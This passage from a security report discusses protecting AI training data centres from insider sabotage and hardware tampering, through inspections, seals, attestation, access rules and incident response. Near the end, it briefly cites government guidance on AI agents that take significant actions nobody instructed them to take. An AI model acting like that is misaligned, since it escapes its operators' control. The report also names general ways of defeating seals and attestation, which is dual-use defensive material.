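A supplier who alters parts before delivery is more like a treaty violator. The supplier usually can't choose which machine a part will end up in, so may have to alter many parts to reach an important machine. Random sampling of new deliveries is therefore a good defence against dishonest suppliers. Finding one machine altered by an insider on site requires a better way of choosing which machines to inspect.

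### Choosing machines by risk

An insider can only alter a machine that he can reach, and usually has to visit it. Suppose that technicians opened 200 of the 10,000 machines in the past month, and that the operator thinks there is an 80% chance that a single altered machine is among them. With 299 perfect inspections, it can check all 200 and choose the other 99 at random from the remaining 9,800. The chance of finding the altered machine is then

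0.8 + 0.2 × (99 / 9,800) ≈ 80%

compared with 3% for a purely random sample. With *q* = 0.5, it would be 40%. The 80% estimate is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the alteration actually happened at the factory, and the machine isn't one of the 200, the chance of finding it falls to 1%, which is worse than random sampling. This is a good reason to keep some inspections random even when the operator has strong suspicions.

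Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, which builds on NIST's security rules, allows inspections at random, at set intervals or in response to warning signs, such as a change in a component's packaging, specifications, factory or seller. Under the draft, each organisation decides how often to inspect, and developers should also test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that security features such as memory isolation and firmware checks work.

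An operator can also use its own warning signs to choose which machines to inspect early. These include unexplained errors, a change in signal quality or a visit that doesn't match a work order. Machines where one fault could do unusual damage, such as switches that carry traffic for many racks, are also worth inspecting early.

### Surprise inspections

An insider who knows when an inspection is due can remove a device beforehand and put it back later, so Baker recommends short notice and random timing for treaty inspections. He notes that states that accept the stronger form of nuclear safeguards agree to admit inspectors on two hours' notice, down from 24 hours under the earlier rule. A company inspecting its own building needn't give any notice, but it has to keep the list of machines to be inspected from the people who schedule repairs.

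Repeated surprise inspections also improve the odds of finding a single altered machine. If inspectors choose 30 of 10,000 machines at random every day, they have a 67% chance of finding an alteration that stays in place for a year when *q* = 1. A fixed rota of 30 inspections a day would cover every machine in 334 days, but an insider could predict each visit. Shuffling the order each year only partly solves this, because an insider who sees a machine pass inspection knows it won't be inspected again until the next round. The operator can fix this by reserving some inspections for machines that have already passed.

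This requires only a modest staff. Shavit suggests that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if the chips come to a central site. At that rate, ten people could inspect 10,000 machines once a year, although X-raying or CT scanning every machine would take many more people.

Surprise inspections don't help much against a device that is in place for only minutes, such as one used to steal a signing key during a repair.

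### Inspection after every repair

A repair gives an insider a legitimate reason to open a machine, so inspecting every repaired machine before it returns to service removes much of the guesswork about where to look. Because the machine is already offline, the inspection adds only a short delay.

At the failure rates in the largest clusters, inspecting after every repair might mean 30 to 80 inspections a day for 100,000 GPUs, if each failure led to a repair. At half an hour per inspection, this would occupy two to five people full time. Many failures need only a restart, so the actual workload should be lower.

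These inspections also have an unusually good reference in the same machine just before the repair. Someone other than the technician can photograph the inside when the cover comes off and again before it goes back on. Every difference between the two sets of pictures should match the work order. This comparison requires no golden sample and isn't affected by normal variation between machines, but it won't reveal an earlier alteration, which will appear in both sets.

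The photographs can't show what is inside a replacement part. Inspectors can X-ray a sample of spares when they arrive and then assign spares to machines at random, so that nobody who handled a spare in the warehouse can predict which machine will receive it.

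## What can provenance records, seals and device identity prove?

An inspection shows a part's condition only at the time. For the rest of the part's life, the operator has to rely on its provenance, meaning its documented origin and history, and on its chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held it, when and where. Seals and cryptographic identities help connect those records to the hardware. All of these are better evidence that a part is genuine than that nobody has altered it.

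### One server from factory to rack

In a compute tray from NVIDIA's GB200 rack, for example, most chips and boards have serial numbers assigned by their makers, who also keep test results for each production batch. The factory that assembles the tray scans those numbers and files them under the tray's own serial number. This as-built list is the first record of the whole tray, and each later handover should add another record.

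| Handover | Record | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Component maker to assembly factory | Serial and batch numbers, test results | Serial numbers are easy to copy |
| Factory to freight carrier | As-built list, packing list, seal numbers | The factory writes its own record |
| Carrier to warehouse | Driver's identity, location log, delivery note | The identity or the location may be false |
| Warehouse to data hall | Seal check, serial-number scan, inspection results | Goods may sit unwatched before the scan |
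| Installer to operator | Rack position, cable ports, firmware versions, acceptance tests | Earlier alterations become part of the baseline |
| Repair technician to operator | Work order, parts removed and fitted, names and times | The technician often writes the entry |

Provenance records are most useful after somebody has found one altered part. If a transceiver turns out to contain something it shouldn't, the operator can look up which others came from the same factory, travelled on the same truck or passed through the same technician's hands. In NVIDIA's example cluster, the operator might then examine a few hundred transceivers first and leave more than 10,000 for later. BAE could not narrow its search this way on HMS Glasgow and had to inspect the whole ship.

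A missing record is weak evidence of tampering, because clerical mistakes are common. If each tray passes through ten handovers and staff miss 1% of the entries, about 10% of trays will have at least one gap in their history, or nearly 1,000 in a cluster of 10,000. The operator needs a rule for those trays, such as inspecting them before installation, or staff will get used to accepting them without checks.

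NIST's SP 800-161 is a guide to managing security risks in supply chains. It isn't specific to AI, but Thiergart and colleagues apply it to AI developers. They want developers to keep an inventory of suppliers, recording what each one provides and how critical it is. Contracts should pass the security requirements down to subcontractors, and the checks should reach suppliers four or five steps removed from the developer.

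They also recommend using several suppliers for critical parts where feasible. It often won't be, given that one company makes 70% of management controller chips. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could help with some components, but private companies can use it only when working for the government.

### Records that are hard to rewrite

An insider who swaps a part may also be able to edit the database. One defence is a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any file into a short number, in such a way that nobody can practically find a different file with the same number. Each new record *r<sub>i</sub>* is hashed together with the previous result:

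*h<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *r<sub>i</sub>*)

If someone later changes the third of ten records, *h*<sub>3</sub> and every value after it change, including *h*<sub>10</sub>. Anyone with a copy of the original *h*<sub>10</sub> can then see that the records have changed. The copy should therefore go to someone who can't edit the records, such as an auditor or a separate security team.

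The chain protects entries only after someone has written them. A technician who fits one part and writes down the serial number of another creates a false record that will pass every later check. It is safer to have the machine report its own parts when it restarts.

### Platform certificates

A platform certificate is a signed list of a computer's components. The manufacturer records the make, model and serial number of each one, along with the identity of the computer's trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip. The manufacturer then signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that it signed exactly this list. The format comes from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body.

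On delivery, the buyer's software checks the signature and verifies that the TPM holds the secret key for the identity on the certificate. A genuine certificate from another machine would fail the second check. The software then reads the serial numbers of the installed components and compares them with the list. After an authorised repair, a signed supplement records the change. NIST's SP 1800-34, a practical guide from 2022, demonstrates the process with commercial laptops and servers.

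Comparing the installed parts with the certificate will catch a missing memory module or a GPU with the wrong serial number, but not an extra component that never identifies itself. If the certificate lists 40 parts and somebody adds a forty-first of this kind, the software still finds 40 and reports a match. A substitute that reports the old part's serial number also passes, because many components report a serial number without any proof that it is theirs. Some newer components can prove their identity with their own cryptographic key, using a standard called SPDM, but screws, plain cables and most small parts on a circuit board can't report anything.

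The signature proves only that the list came from the manufacturer. A factory that installs altered chips can still produce an accurate, validly signed certificate for them.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft includes a NIST suggestion that customised equipment makes substitution easier to detect, since an off-the-shelf replacement won't match. This conflicts a little with buying some equipment anonymously to avoid a targeted attack, because the whole supply chain can identify the customer from an order for customised servers.

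### Seals

A seal is meant to show whether someone has opened a container, but it doesn't necessarily make the container harder to open. It may be a numbered loop through a trailer's door handles, an adhesive label across the edge of a server, or an electronic device that records each opening. Whoever applies the seal records its number, and whoever receives the goods checks the seal's number and condition.

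Seals have performed poorly in tests. In the 1990s, Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States studied 94 kinds of seal, many of them used in critical applications, and found quick, cheap and simple ways to defeat them all. Expensive seals weren't reliably better than cheap ones. Johnston's team later extended the work to more than 200 kinds, with similar results. The testers were specialists who could practise first, so a technician acting on impulse would do worse, but an attacker with a state's support could also practise.

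Johnston and Garcia also concluded that small changes to many seals, or to how people use them, would improve them a lot. An inspector who knows what a tampered seal looks like is more likely to spot tampering than one who only reads the seal's number. Operators can give inspectors a photograph of each seal as applied, and can lock up and count unused seals. The person who opens a server for repair shouldn't be the one who certifies the new seal.

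Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has opened one server in 10,000, that inspectors would notice half of those openings from damage to the seal, and that ordinary handling damages one in 200 seals on other servers. A damaged seal then makes tampering about 100 times as likely, raising the probability from 0.01% to about 1%, while an intact seal halves it to about 0.005%. With numbers close to these, a damaged seal is a good reason to open the server and look, but a planned inspection is still worth doing if the seal is intact.

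### Attestation step by step

Attestation can provide stronger evidence of an electronic device's identity than a label or a seal. Thiergart and colleagues want a design for accelerators that works roughly as follows.

1. During manufacture, the maker puts a secret key permanently into the chip, for example by setting tiny fuses, and keeps a record of the matching public key. The server that contains the chip can't read the secret key.

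2. When the chip starts, it measures each piece of firmware before running it. The measurement is a hash, and the chip combines the hashes in order. If *f<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*th piece of firmware, the running total is *M<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*M*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *H*(*f<sub>i</sub>*)). A change to any piece, or to their order, gives a different final value *M*.

3. A verifier, which is a separate computer that the operator trusts, sends the chip a new random number *n*.

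4. The chip signs *n* and *M* together, along with details of its settings, and sends back the result.

5. The verifier checks that the signature matches a public key on the maker's list, that *n* is the number it just sent, and that *M* matches an approved version of the firmware.

The random number stops anyone from replaying a report recorded before the chip was compromised. The measurement can begin with a small piece of code built into the chip, because software that an attacker had already changed could falsify its own measurement.

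A mismatch usually has an ordinary explanation. If 0.5% of 100,000 accelerators miss a firmware update, the verifier will raise 500 alerts without any attacker involved. The operator should therefore keep approved values for older versions too, so that it can distinguish outdated firmware from unrecognised firmware.

A measurement taken at start-up doesn't reveal changes made later, and a training run can last for weeks. Thiergart and colleagues propose repeating the verification continuously and keeping the results in a log that reveals any editing. They also want accelerators to reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even when an attacker has full control of the server. That would block tampered firmware unless the attacker also had the signing key.

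### An added wire has nothing to attest

Attestation covers only the chip that signs the report and the firmware it measures. If somebody attaches a wire to the board beside that chip, the key and firmware don't change, so the report is still valid. It also stays valid if a cable is damaged, a cooling pipe is blocked or an optical splitter is added. A GPU's report doesn't cover the network card or the management controller in the same tray, which need their own reports.

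A passive cable has no chip to hold a key, so an operator can't use cryptography to verify which cable it is. A transceiver has a small memory that stores its maker, model and serial number, but another module can store the same text. Reading the serial number helps find mistakes and careless substitutions. To identify the cable itself, an operator has to measure its physical properties, such as the impedance and backscatter fingerprints, and most of these measurements still need special instruments.

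Attestation can also fail at its intended purpose. An attacker who obtained a signing key through one of the 2025 memory-bus attacks could sign a false report on a different machine, and the report would pass every check in step 5. When an attacker can get physical access to a processor, the reliability of its attestation depends on how well the signing key is protected.

### Encryption between accelerators

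Identity keys can also help protect the links between accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires two accelerators to each prove their identity before they exchange any data, without relying on their host servers. It also requires everything that passes between them to be encrypted. These requirements would cover scale-up networks such as NVLink.

Encryption alone hides the data. To detect changes, the sender also computes a tag from the encrypted message *c*, a message counter *i* and a secret key *k* that the two accelerators share:

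*t* = MAC<sub>*k*</sub>(*i*, *c*)

MAC stands for message authentication code. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. An ordinary network checksum catches accidental errors, but anyone who changes the message can calculate a new checksum to match. Calculating a matching tag requires knowing *k*. A random guess at a 128-bit tag would succeed about once in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> attempts. The counter lets the receiver reject a message that somebody has recorded and sent again.

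| What a person does to the link | Effect of encryption and authentication |
|---|---|
| Reads the data | The content is unreadable, though its timing and volume are still visible |
| Changes or replays the data | The receiver rejects it |
| Connects an unknown device | The device can't prove its identity, so the accelerators won't exchange data with it |
| Cuts the link | None |
| Weakens the signal or slows the link | None |

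Against sabotage, the main benefit of protecting a link is that corruption becomes visible. If someone alters gradients on a protected link, the receiver rejects the messages and the link's counters record the rejections. The tampering then delays training, which is much easier to notice than a model trained on wrong numbers. But the accelerator has to decrypt the data before computing on it, so a defective or altered chip can still produce wrong results and send them with a valid tag.

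Some switches reduce traffic by adding up gradients as they pass through. With ordinary encryption, a switch can't do this unless it has the keys, so the operator must either trust the switches as much as the accelerators or give up the reduction in traffic.

For links between buildings, the draft calls for two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that an attacker would need to compromise both. If each had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that both were would be 1 in 10,000. However, the second device makes the link less reliable, because traffic stops if either one fails. If each is out of service 0.1% of the time, the link is down about 0.2% of the time. Thiergart and colleagues list the design of backup arrangements among their open questions. They are also unsure whether any number of such devices can secure a long-distance link against the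 most capable states.

### What accelerator makers leave out

All of these protections depend on the chip's secrets being safe from someone who has physical access to it. But Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from their threat models. A buyer therefore can't treat valid attestation as proof that nobody has tampered with the hardware. The exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly worries about other customers' software, but it leaves a serious gap for a company worried about its own technicians.

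In January 2026, NVIDIA announced its Vera Rubin rack as the first to provide confidential computing across a whole rack, covering the CPUs, the GPUs and the scale-up links between them. Encrypting the links should make eavesdropping inside the rack harder, but it does not guarantee that the hardware will resist someone who opens the case. A buyer who needs that resistance should ask for it in the contract.

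The draft goes much further, calling for protection against tampering wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted data, including the cores that do the arithmetic. It also calls for chip makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture. It says an accelerator might respond to an attack by erasing its sensitive data. That would be a good defence against theft, but a saboteur might trigger the erasure deliberately. An operator who adopts this defence would need to store recent checkpoints elsewhere and keep a record of who was near the machine.

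Such features take years to develop and have to be in the design before the chip goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to negotiate with chip makers while designs can still change. They are aiming for 2028 or 2029, which leaves the companies little time, and they list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be ready by then. They consider Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, a promising alternative. In this design, the accelerator controls access to its own memory without relying on the server's main processor being secure. This is meant to protect against a compromised server and wouldn't stop someone from damaging a cable.

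### How custody broke down on the road

The freight thefts of 2026 show how a chain of custody can fail even when the paperwork looks right. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* relays the two main cases from an NBC News investigation. In the first, off-duty police officers were among the escorts for a trailer carrying $13 million of server equipment to Fayetteville, Georgia. A car hit the escort vehicle, the escorts stopped, and the trailer drove on and disappeared. In the second, thieves used the same method to steal $10 million of rack components going from California to Texas. An app was tracking that shipment, but investigators found that somebody had apparently faked its coordinates.

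*Wired* reported two attacks of this kind in California. It couldn't verify them independently, according to TechSpot, although two other people in the freight industry had heard of them. Investigators suspect that the truck drivers were involved.

Most thefts are quieter. Some thieves trick a freight broker or trucking company into revealing a password, use its account to bid on a real shipment, and send a driver with false papers to collect it. Others buy a legitimate carrier's federal registration number. In either case, the warehouse hands the goods to what looks like the right company and files a record that looks correct. The California Highway Patrol says thieves used impersonation and forged documents to take eight pallets of network switches made for Meta. In April, thieves allegedly took 34,560 optical transceiver cables and 96 switch modules being shipped from Mississippi to Texas.

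In Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, David Warrick of Overhaul, a freight-monitoring company, says the gangs stealing this equipment have penetrated the supply chain "at all levels", including drivers and warehouse operators. If he is right, many of these thefts also involve insiders, though the insiders work for the shippers.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy*, puts losses from all cargo theft at $725 million in 2025. The tracking firm CargoNet estimates losses of $304.6 million for the second quarter of 2026 alone, up from $135.7 million a year earlier. Losses rose even though incidents in the United States and Canada fell by 26% to 677. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* partly attributes thieves' interest in this hardware to US export controls.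 An NVIDIA server that costs about $550,000 in the United States sells for more than $1.1 million in China. Yet shipments worth several million dollars routinely travel as ordinary freight with no special security.

These figures cover every kind of cargo, and Brink doesn't claim that AI equipment accounts for most of the crime. He cautions in the trade publication FreightWaves that many thefts go unreported and that jurisdictions classify them differently.

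The thieves want to sell the equipment, and there is no sign that any of them wanted to sabotage it. A saboteur would need it to arrive. But a false driver who can steal a trailer could instead keep it for a few hours, tamper with the equipment and then deliver it, as the NSA reportedly did with network equipment. The delivery note would look normal. The clearest trace might be a journey that took longer than expected, if the location log was genuine.

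Some inexpensive defences are available to the warehouse, which can call the carrier on a number it already has, and check the driver's licence and the truck against the booking before releasing anything. A tracker hidden in the cargo provides a check on the one attached to the trailer. Kundu's *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* describes a stolen trailer of copper wire that investigators found in a yard near Chicago through its embedded tracker, although the thieves had changed the number plate. The investigators also found a second trailer there, with about $1 million of data centre equipment from Florida, which the suspects had left a week earlier.

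### Goods that come back

That week leaves a permanent gap in the chain of custody. The police can establish where the trailer was, but probably not everyone who opened it. Recovered equipment may be in its original boxes with the right serial numbers, and its chips may pass attestation, because it is genuine, even though strangers had it.

Thiergart and colleagues adopt a NIST rule on inspecting components that have left the organisation's control, which covers recovered goods. A careful operator would store these goods apart from other stock, photograph the packaging and seals before opening them, and compare every serial number with the factory's list. It would then reinstall any firmware and inspect the hardware as thoroughly as it would a suspicious delivery from an unknown seller.

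Whether recovered hardware is worth inspecting depends on the part. Eight pallets of switches are few enough to open and examine one by one. X-raying 34,560 transceiver cables at two minutes each would take 1,152 hours, or about 29 working weeks for one person. Checking only a small sample could easily miss a handful of altered cables. It would be simpler to keep recovered cables out of the training cluster and use them where a fault would do little harm. If an insurer has already paid for replacements, the operator may not need the recovered cables.

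Another operator could buy stolen hardware as spares, either from an insurer selling recovered goods or, if the police never find the goods, on the second-hand market. Victims should therefore give the manufacturer the serial numbers of everything stolen, including anything later recovered, so that buyers can check before they install it. A manufacturer might also notice a stolen accelerator when its new owner asks for a repair or an attestation check. Both checks work only if the original owner recorded the serial numbers before the shipment left.

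## How can access rules and monitoring limit what one person can do?

Records and seals help an operator work out who could have altered a machine, while access rules can stop anyone from being alone with it. The draft SL5 standard contains detailed rules of this kind, which Thiergart and colleagues adapted largely from those US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold classified information.

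### Who may enter, and with whom

The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to the most capable models and to critical security equipment. Level 1 covers ordinary corporate access, and level 5 covers the custodians of model weights.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
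| 3 | The same form, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | The form plus interviews with the employee and referees | Giving notice of travel, needing a second person's approval for critical operations |
| 5 | As for level 4, with intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

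The form resembles the one the US government uses for security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources it can legally use. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

Under the draft, equipment on the protected network must be in a "Red Zone". Only level 5 staff may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times, a rule known as two-person integrity. Everyone else, including level 4 employees and vendor engineers, needs a level 5 escort throughout, and the company logs everything they do. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, calls such an area a "no-lone zone" in its security manual and states that the aim is for at least one other person to witness every action.

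This fits a floor technician's work poorly. Someone who replaces fans and cables doesn't need to see model weights, but the company would have to either vet him as thoroughly as a custodian or escort him on every visit.

The second person also has to understand the work. A guard who knows nothing about servers could watch a technician fit the wrong part and not notice. It is better to pair technicians who could each do the repair, and to have the second check the new part against the work order before the cover goes back on.

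### Doors, sensors and conduits

A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. Each entrance has a mantrap, a small vestibule with two doors that can't both be open at once. People have to prove their identity in more than one way, and sensors detect anyone following close behind. These measures make it hard to use a borrowed badge or slip in after a colleague, so the door log is more likely to show who was inside.

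Other sensors cover the entry points and detect movement in the room. Under the intelligence agencies' rules, guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open and within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Running servers are probably closer to the first case. Even 5 minutes is longer than the 3 minutes reported for the TEE.fail attack, so guards might arrive too late to prevent a similar attack, though perhaps in time to catch the person. Motion sensors work best in an empty hall and are little use against a technician who is supposed to be there.

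The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires a protected distribution system, meaning a hardened or alarmed conduit, for all cables that carry traffic out of the Red Zone from machines with direct access to the weights. The usual government rule covers only unencrypted traffic, but the draft covers encrypted traffic too. This makes sense as a defense against sabotage, because encryption doesn't stop anyone from cutting or damaging a cable.

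The requirement ends at the edge of the Red Zone, so it doesn't cover the cables inside the hall, which may number in the hundreds of thousands. Enclosing them all would slow every repair. Their protection depends on two-person integrity and the measurements described earlier.

The draft's ban on wireless devices, microphones and cameras in Red Zones may hinder inspection. The rule seems to be aimed at conferencing equipment, but taken literally it would also stop inspectors from photographing a server before and after a repair. An operator would need an explicit exception, perhaps for a wired camera that never leaves the room.

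The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

### Matching visits to work orders

Door logs are much more useful when compared with other records. In reconciliation, software checks every door entry, opened rack and link interruption against approved work orders, which state who should be working on which machine and when. Someone then investigates anything that doesn't match.

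| Mismatch | Possible innocent reason | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone entered without a work order | An urgent call-out, late paperwork | Who asked for the visit |
| Someone opened a different rack from the one in the order | A wrong label | The opened rack's seals and contents |
| A rack opened but nobody entered the room | A faulty sensor, a wrong clock | Who else was in the building |
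| A link dropped that the order doesn't mention | A disturbed neighbouring cable | Signal quality and serial numbers |
| A technician closed an order without opening a rack | A repair done remotely | Whether the spare part is still in stock |

The workload depends mostly on clerical errors. Suppose a large cluster has 80 repairs a day, each repair produces five records, and 2% of the records contain a mistake. That makes eight mismatches a day, which a small team could resolve.

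Link interruptions need a narrower rule because the largest networks have several a minute, and nearly all happen with nobody nearby. Investigating one makes sense only if somebody was in that part of the hall, or if the link came back with a weaker signal or a different serial number.

Reconciling the door log with work orders can't detect tampering during an approved repair to the right machine, so inspection after repairs matters. It also fails if an insider can write his own work orders. To prevent that, one person should report a fault, another should approve the repair, and software should choose the technicians. The people who manage the door log shouldn't be able to edit the work orders.

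Thiergart and colleagues don't describe this procedure step by step. The closest thing in their draft is a NIST rule that calls for analysing technical and non-technical information about possible insiders in one place.

### From a link drop to a decision

A hypothetical example shows how work orders, rack sensors and link monitoring can be used together. A training run on 10,000 accelerators saves a checkpoint every hour. At 02:14 a server's optical link drops, and two minutes later it comes back with the received light down 1.2 decibels, or about 24%. Two technicians are in the hall at the time with an order to replace a part in rack 12. The link is in rack 17, which a sensor shows was open from 02:11 to 02:19. At 03:00 the software flags the mismatch between the work order and the rack that was opened.

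The engineer on duty isolates the server by moving its work to a spare and disabling its network ports, but leaves it powered on because switching it off would erase its memory. A guard keeps everyone away from the rack. Training continues, and the operator marks every checkpoint from 03:00 onwards as unverified.

To preserve evidence, investigators copy the logs from the server, its management controller, the switch, the doors and the rack sensors. They give a hash of each file to someone outside the maintenance team, so that nobody can alter the logs unnoticed. They compare the devices' clocks, since a difference of a few minutes could make it look as if the technicians were at the wrong rack. They also stop old checkpoints from being deleted automatically, because they may need the one from 02:00.

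Two people who weren't on that shift photograph the rack, then check the cable, both transceivers and the inside of the server against earlier records. They clean the connectors and measure the light again only after these checks. Another investigator asks each technician separately what happened, as they would for any unexplained fault.

**Returning to a checkpoint.** A bad cable rarely changes results, so if the server is untouched, the operator can keep the work. If someone may have opened the server, engineers can replay its calculations from 02:11 to 03:00 on another machine. If the results differ, the operator would have to go back to the 02:00 checkpoint, because every later update started from weights that may be wrong. Going back at 08:00 would discard six hours of training, or 60,000 accelerator-hours, so the replay is worth doing first.

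| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| A misleading rack label and a dirty connector, with normal light after cleaning | Return the server to service and correct the label |
| Low light even after cleaning, but no foreign part | Replace and keep the cable and transceivers, and inspect some other machines the pair visited |
| A substituted part or an added component | Preserve it, return to the 02:00 checkpoint if it could have changed any data, suspend both technicians' access, call the police and inspect every machine they visited |

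The steps are similar to those in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from three US government agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA. It covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and includes retaining evidence and verifying containment before work resumes. But it is about AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, and its definition of an incident excludes actions directed by an adversary, so an operator has to adapt it for human saboteurs. It also recommends telling the government about incidents and sharing information publicly. Doing the same for hardware sabotage would start to build a record of confirmed cases, which does not yet exist.

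### Warning signs and false accusations

NIST, as quoted by Thiergart and colleagues, says there is "compelling evidence" that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. The ByteDance intern's reported quarrel over computing resources fits this pattern.

These signs are more useful for explaining a case afterwards than for predicting one, because most unhappy employees never sabotage anything. If one of 500 people with access were a saboteur, a sign found in 5% of innocent staff would wrongly flag about 25 people. NIST gives no figures for how often such signs lead to false accusations. It recommends using them to focus monitoring, a much weaker step than treating them as evidence of guilt.

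They may also miss the most dangerous insiders. The UK's protective security authority, NPSA, warns that recruiting insiders has become an attractive way for hostile actors to gain access to data centres. Someone who takes a bribe or gives in to a threat may get on well with everyone at work. The draft's rules on foreign contacts and second jobs seem better suited to that case than watching for bad moods.

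A false accusation can also damage security. Technicians who expect to be blamed may hide mistakes, such as knocking a cable loose, which leaves investigators with more unexplained faults. NPSA sees the workforce as a way to multiply a site's ability to detect threats, which depends on people's willingness to speak up. An operator can encourage this by promising not to punish mistakes that staff report promptly. If it has to suspend someone's access during an investigation, it can treat everyone who was present the same way, keep paying them, and let them see and respond to the records.

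### Cost, staff and privacy

Escorts would be a large running cost. If each repair takes an hour and two level 5 staff have to accompany an outside technician, a site with 30 to 80 repairs a day would need 60 to 160 hours of escorts' time a day, or about 8 to 20 full shifts. Grouping nearby repairs into one visit would reduce this, but some machines would wait longer for repair.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* says its design for data centres that run finished models is unsuitable for general use because of its restricted physical access, fixed software and limited connectivity. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A training cluster needs more frequent changes, so the restrictions would probably be more disruptive there.

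The rules are hardest to apply during construction, when many subcontractors come and go and every week of delay is expensive. Vetting all of them to level 5 isn't realistic. An operator could instead treat the building as untrusted until it is finished, inspect it thoroughly, and apply the full rules once the accelerators start to arrive. The walls, doors and conduits still have to be in the original plans because they are hard to add later. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but doesn't expect them to operate at that level from the start.

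Governments could offset some of the cost and delay of extra security by offering cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a certain security level, as Thiergart suggested in her 2025 talk *Security*. An exemption could save more time than the extra security takes, though it would have to keep fire and electrical safety rules in place.

There may not be enough vetted people either. Thiergart said that US clearances take too long for the AI industry and that AI companies depend heavily on technical staff who aren't US citizens. She also said the strict division of information common in government programmes would reduce productivity too much. She was speaking mostly about engineers and researchers, but slow clearances would also be a problem for a data centre that needs cleared technicians around the clock. The draft leaves open how to screen people from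 other countries to an equivalent standard.

Monitoring staff also raises privacy problems. NIST says using personnel records to look for insider threats could raise significant concerns, and that lawyers should be involved. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws. The Illinois law covers biometric data such as fingerprints, which many access systems use.

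Reconciliation is less intrusive than most of these measures because it mainly tracks doors, racks and machines. It makes sense to start there and look into someone's private life only for a specific reason. Staff should also know in advance what the company records and how long it keeps those records.

### When two insiders work together

Two-person integrity fails if both people are in on the plan. NIST suggests rotating such duties to reduce the risk, and a simple calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that two of 50 technicians are working together and that software pairs everyone at random for each shift. The chance that it pairs those two on a given shift is 1 in 49, or about 2%. The chance that it pairs them at least once in *s* shifts is

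1 − (48/49)<sup>*s*</sup>

which is 64% after 49 shifts and over 99% after 250. Rotation therefore stops them from choosing the day, but it won't keep them apart for a year. If the software also assigns the repairs, they can't choose the machine. That is a good defence against someone who needs a particular server, but a weaker one against a saboteur who only wants to slow the run, because one slow machine anywhere is enough.

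If a separate team inspects each repair, tampering can pass inspection only if a third person joins the plot or misses the change. Recruiting more people is risky because anyone approached might report the plot. If each person had an even chance of reporting it, two people would both stay silent a quarter of the time, and three would all stay silent an eighth of the time. The real odds are unknown, and a skilled recruiter would choose targets carefully.

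Thiergart and colleagues call their five vetting levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but they don't claim that vetting would keep such people out. They consider two-person approval particularly important because private vetting is limited. To do better, they say, companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. But government help could bring back the delays Thiergart complained about in her talk, unless the government created a faster process for AI companies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme covering personnel and building security as well as hardware and software.

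### What data centres do now

*Managing data center access* (Heslin and Lawrence, 2019), a report for the data-centre advisory body Uptime Institute, found that data centres widely used common access technologies. For shared data centres, Security Magazine recommends mantraps, bag searches on entry and exit, and a combination of card, PIN and biometric checks, though the recommendations don't show how many sites use these measures.

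Lehigh University's *Data Center Security Procedure* is an example of ordinary practice at two small data centres. The university logs every badge entry, reviews access once a year, and removes departing employees' access on their last day. That last rule would have helped the contractor that dismissed twin brothers but forgot to remove one brother's access. Certain managers can ask to see the badge log, which is enough for investigating a known incident, but reconciliation requires somebody to check the log every day.

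Guards may also be outside contractors. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* describes one contractor, Salute, as serving 80% of data centre operators worldwide and offering security staff from construction to daily operation. An operator that vets its technicians but not its contracted guards would leave a gap in its security.

AI companies seem to be well short of SL5. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing Security Level 2 and approaching level 3, which is meant to withstand insiders and professional criminals. Companies may have improved since. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also says current best practice doesn't reach SL5, and forecasts that on the present path companies won't reach it before AI automates much of AI research. The institute's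 chief executive co-leads the task force, so it has an interest in stressing the gap, but nothing in the documented practices contradicts this assessment.

Official standards cover little of this so far. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), an analysis of gaps in existing standards, counts sophisticated insiders and states among the main threats. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026), Sara Shah and Tal Feldman suggest that regulators set minimum standards for building access, staff screening and checks on incoming hardware.

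NIST's July draft lists insiders and the hardware supply chain among its threats, but Guo and Tomlinson leave buildings, staff and suppliers to separate work. The draft's public comment period closed on 25 September.

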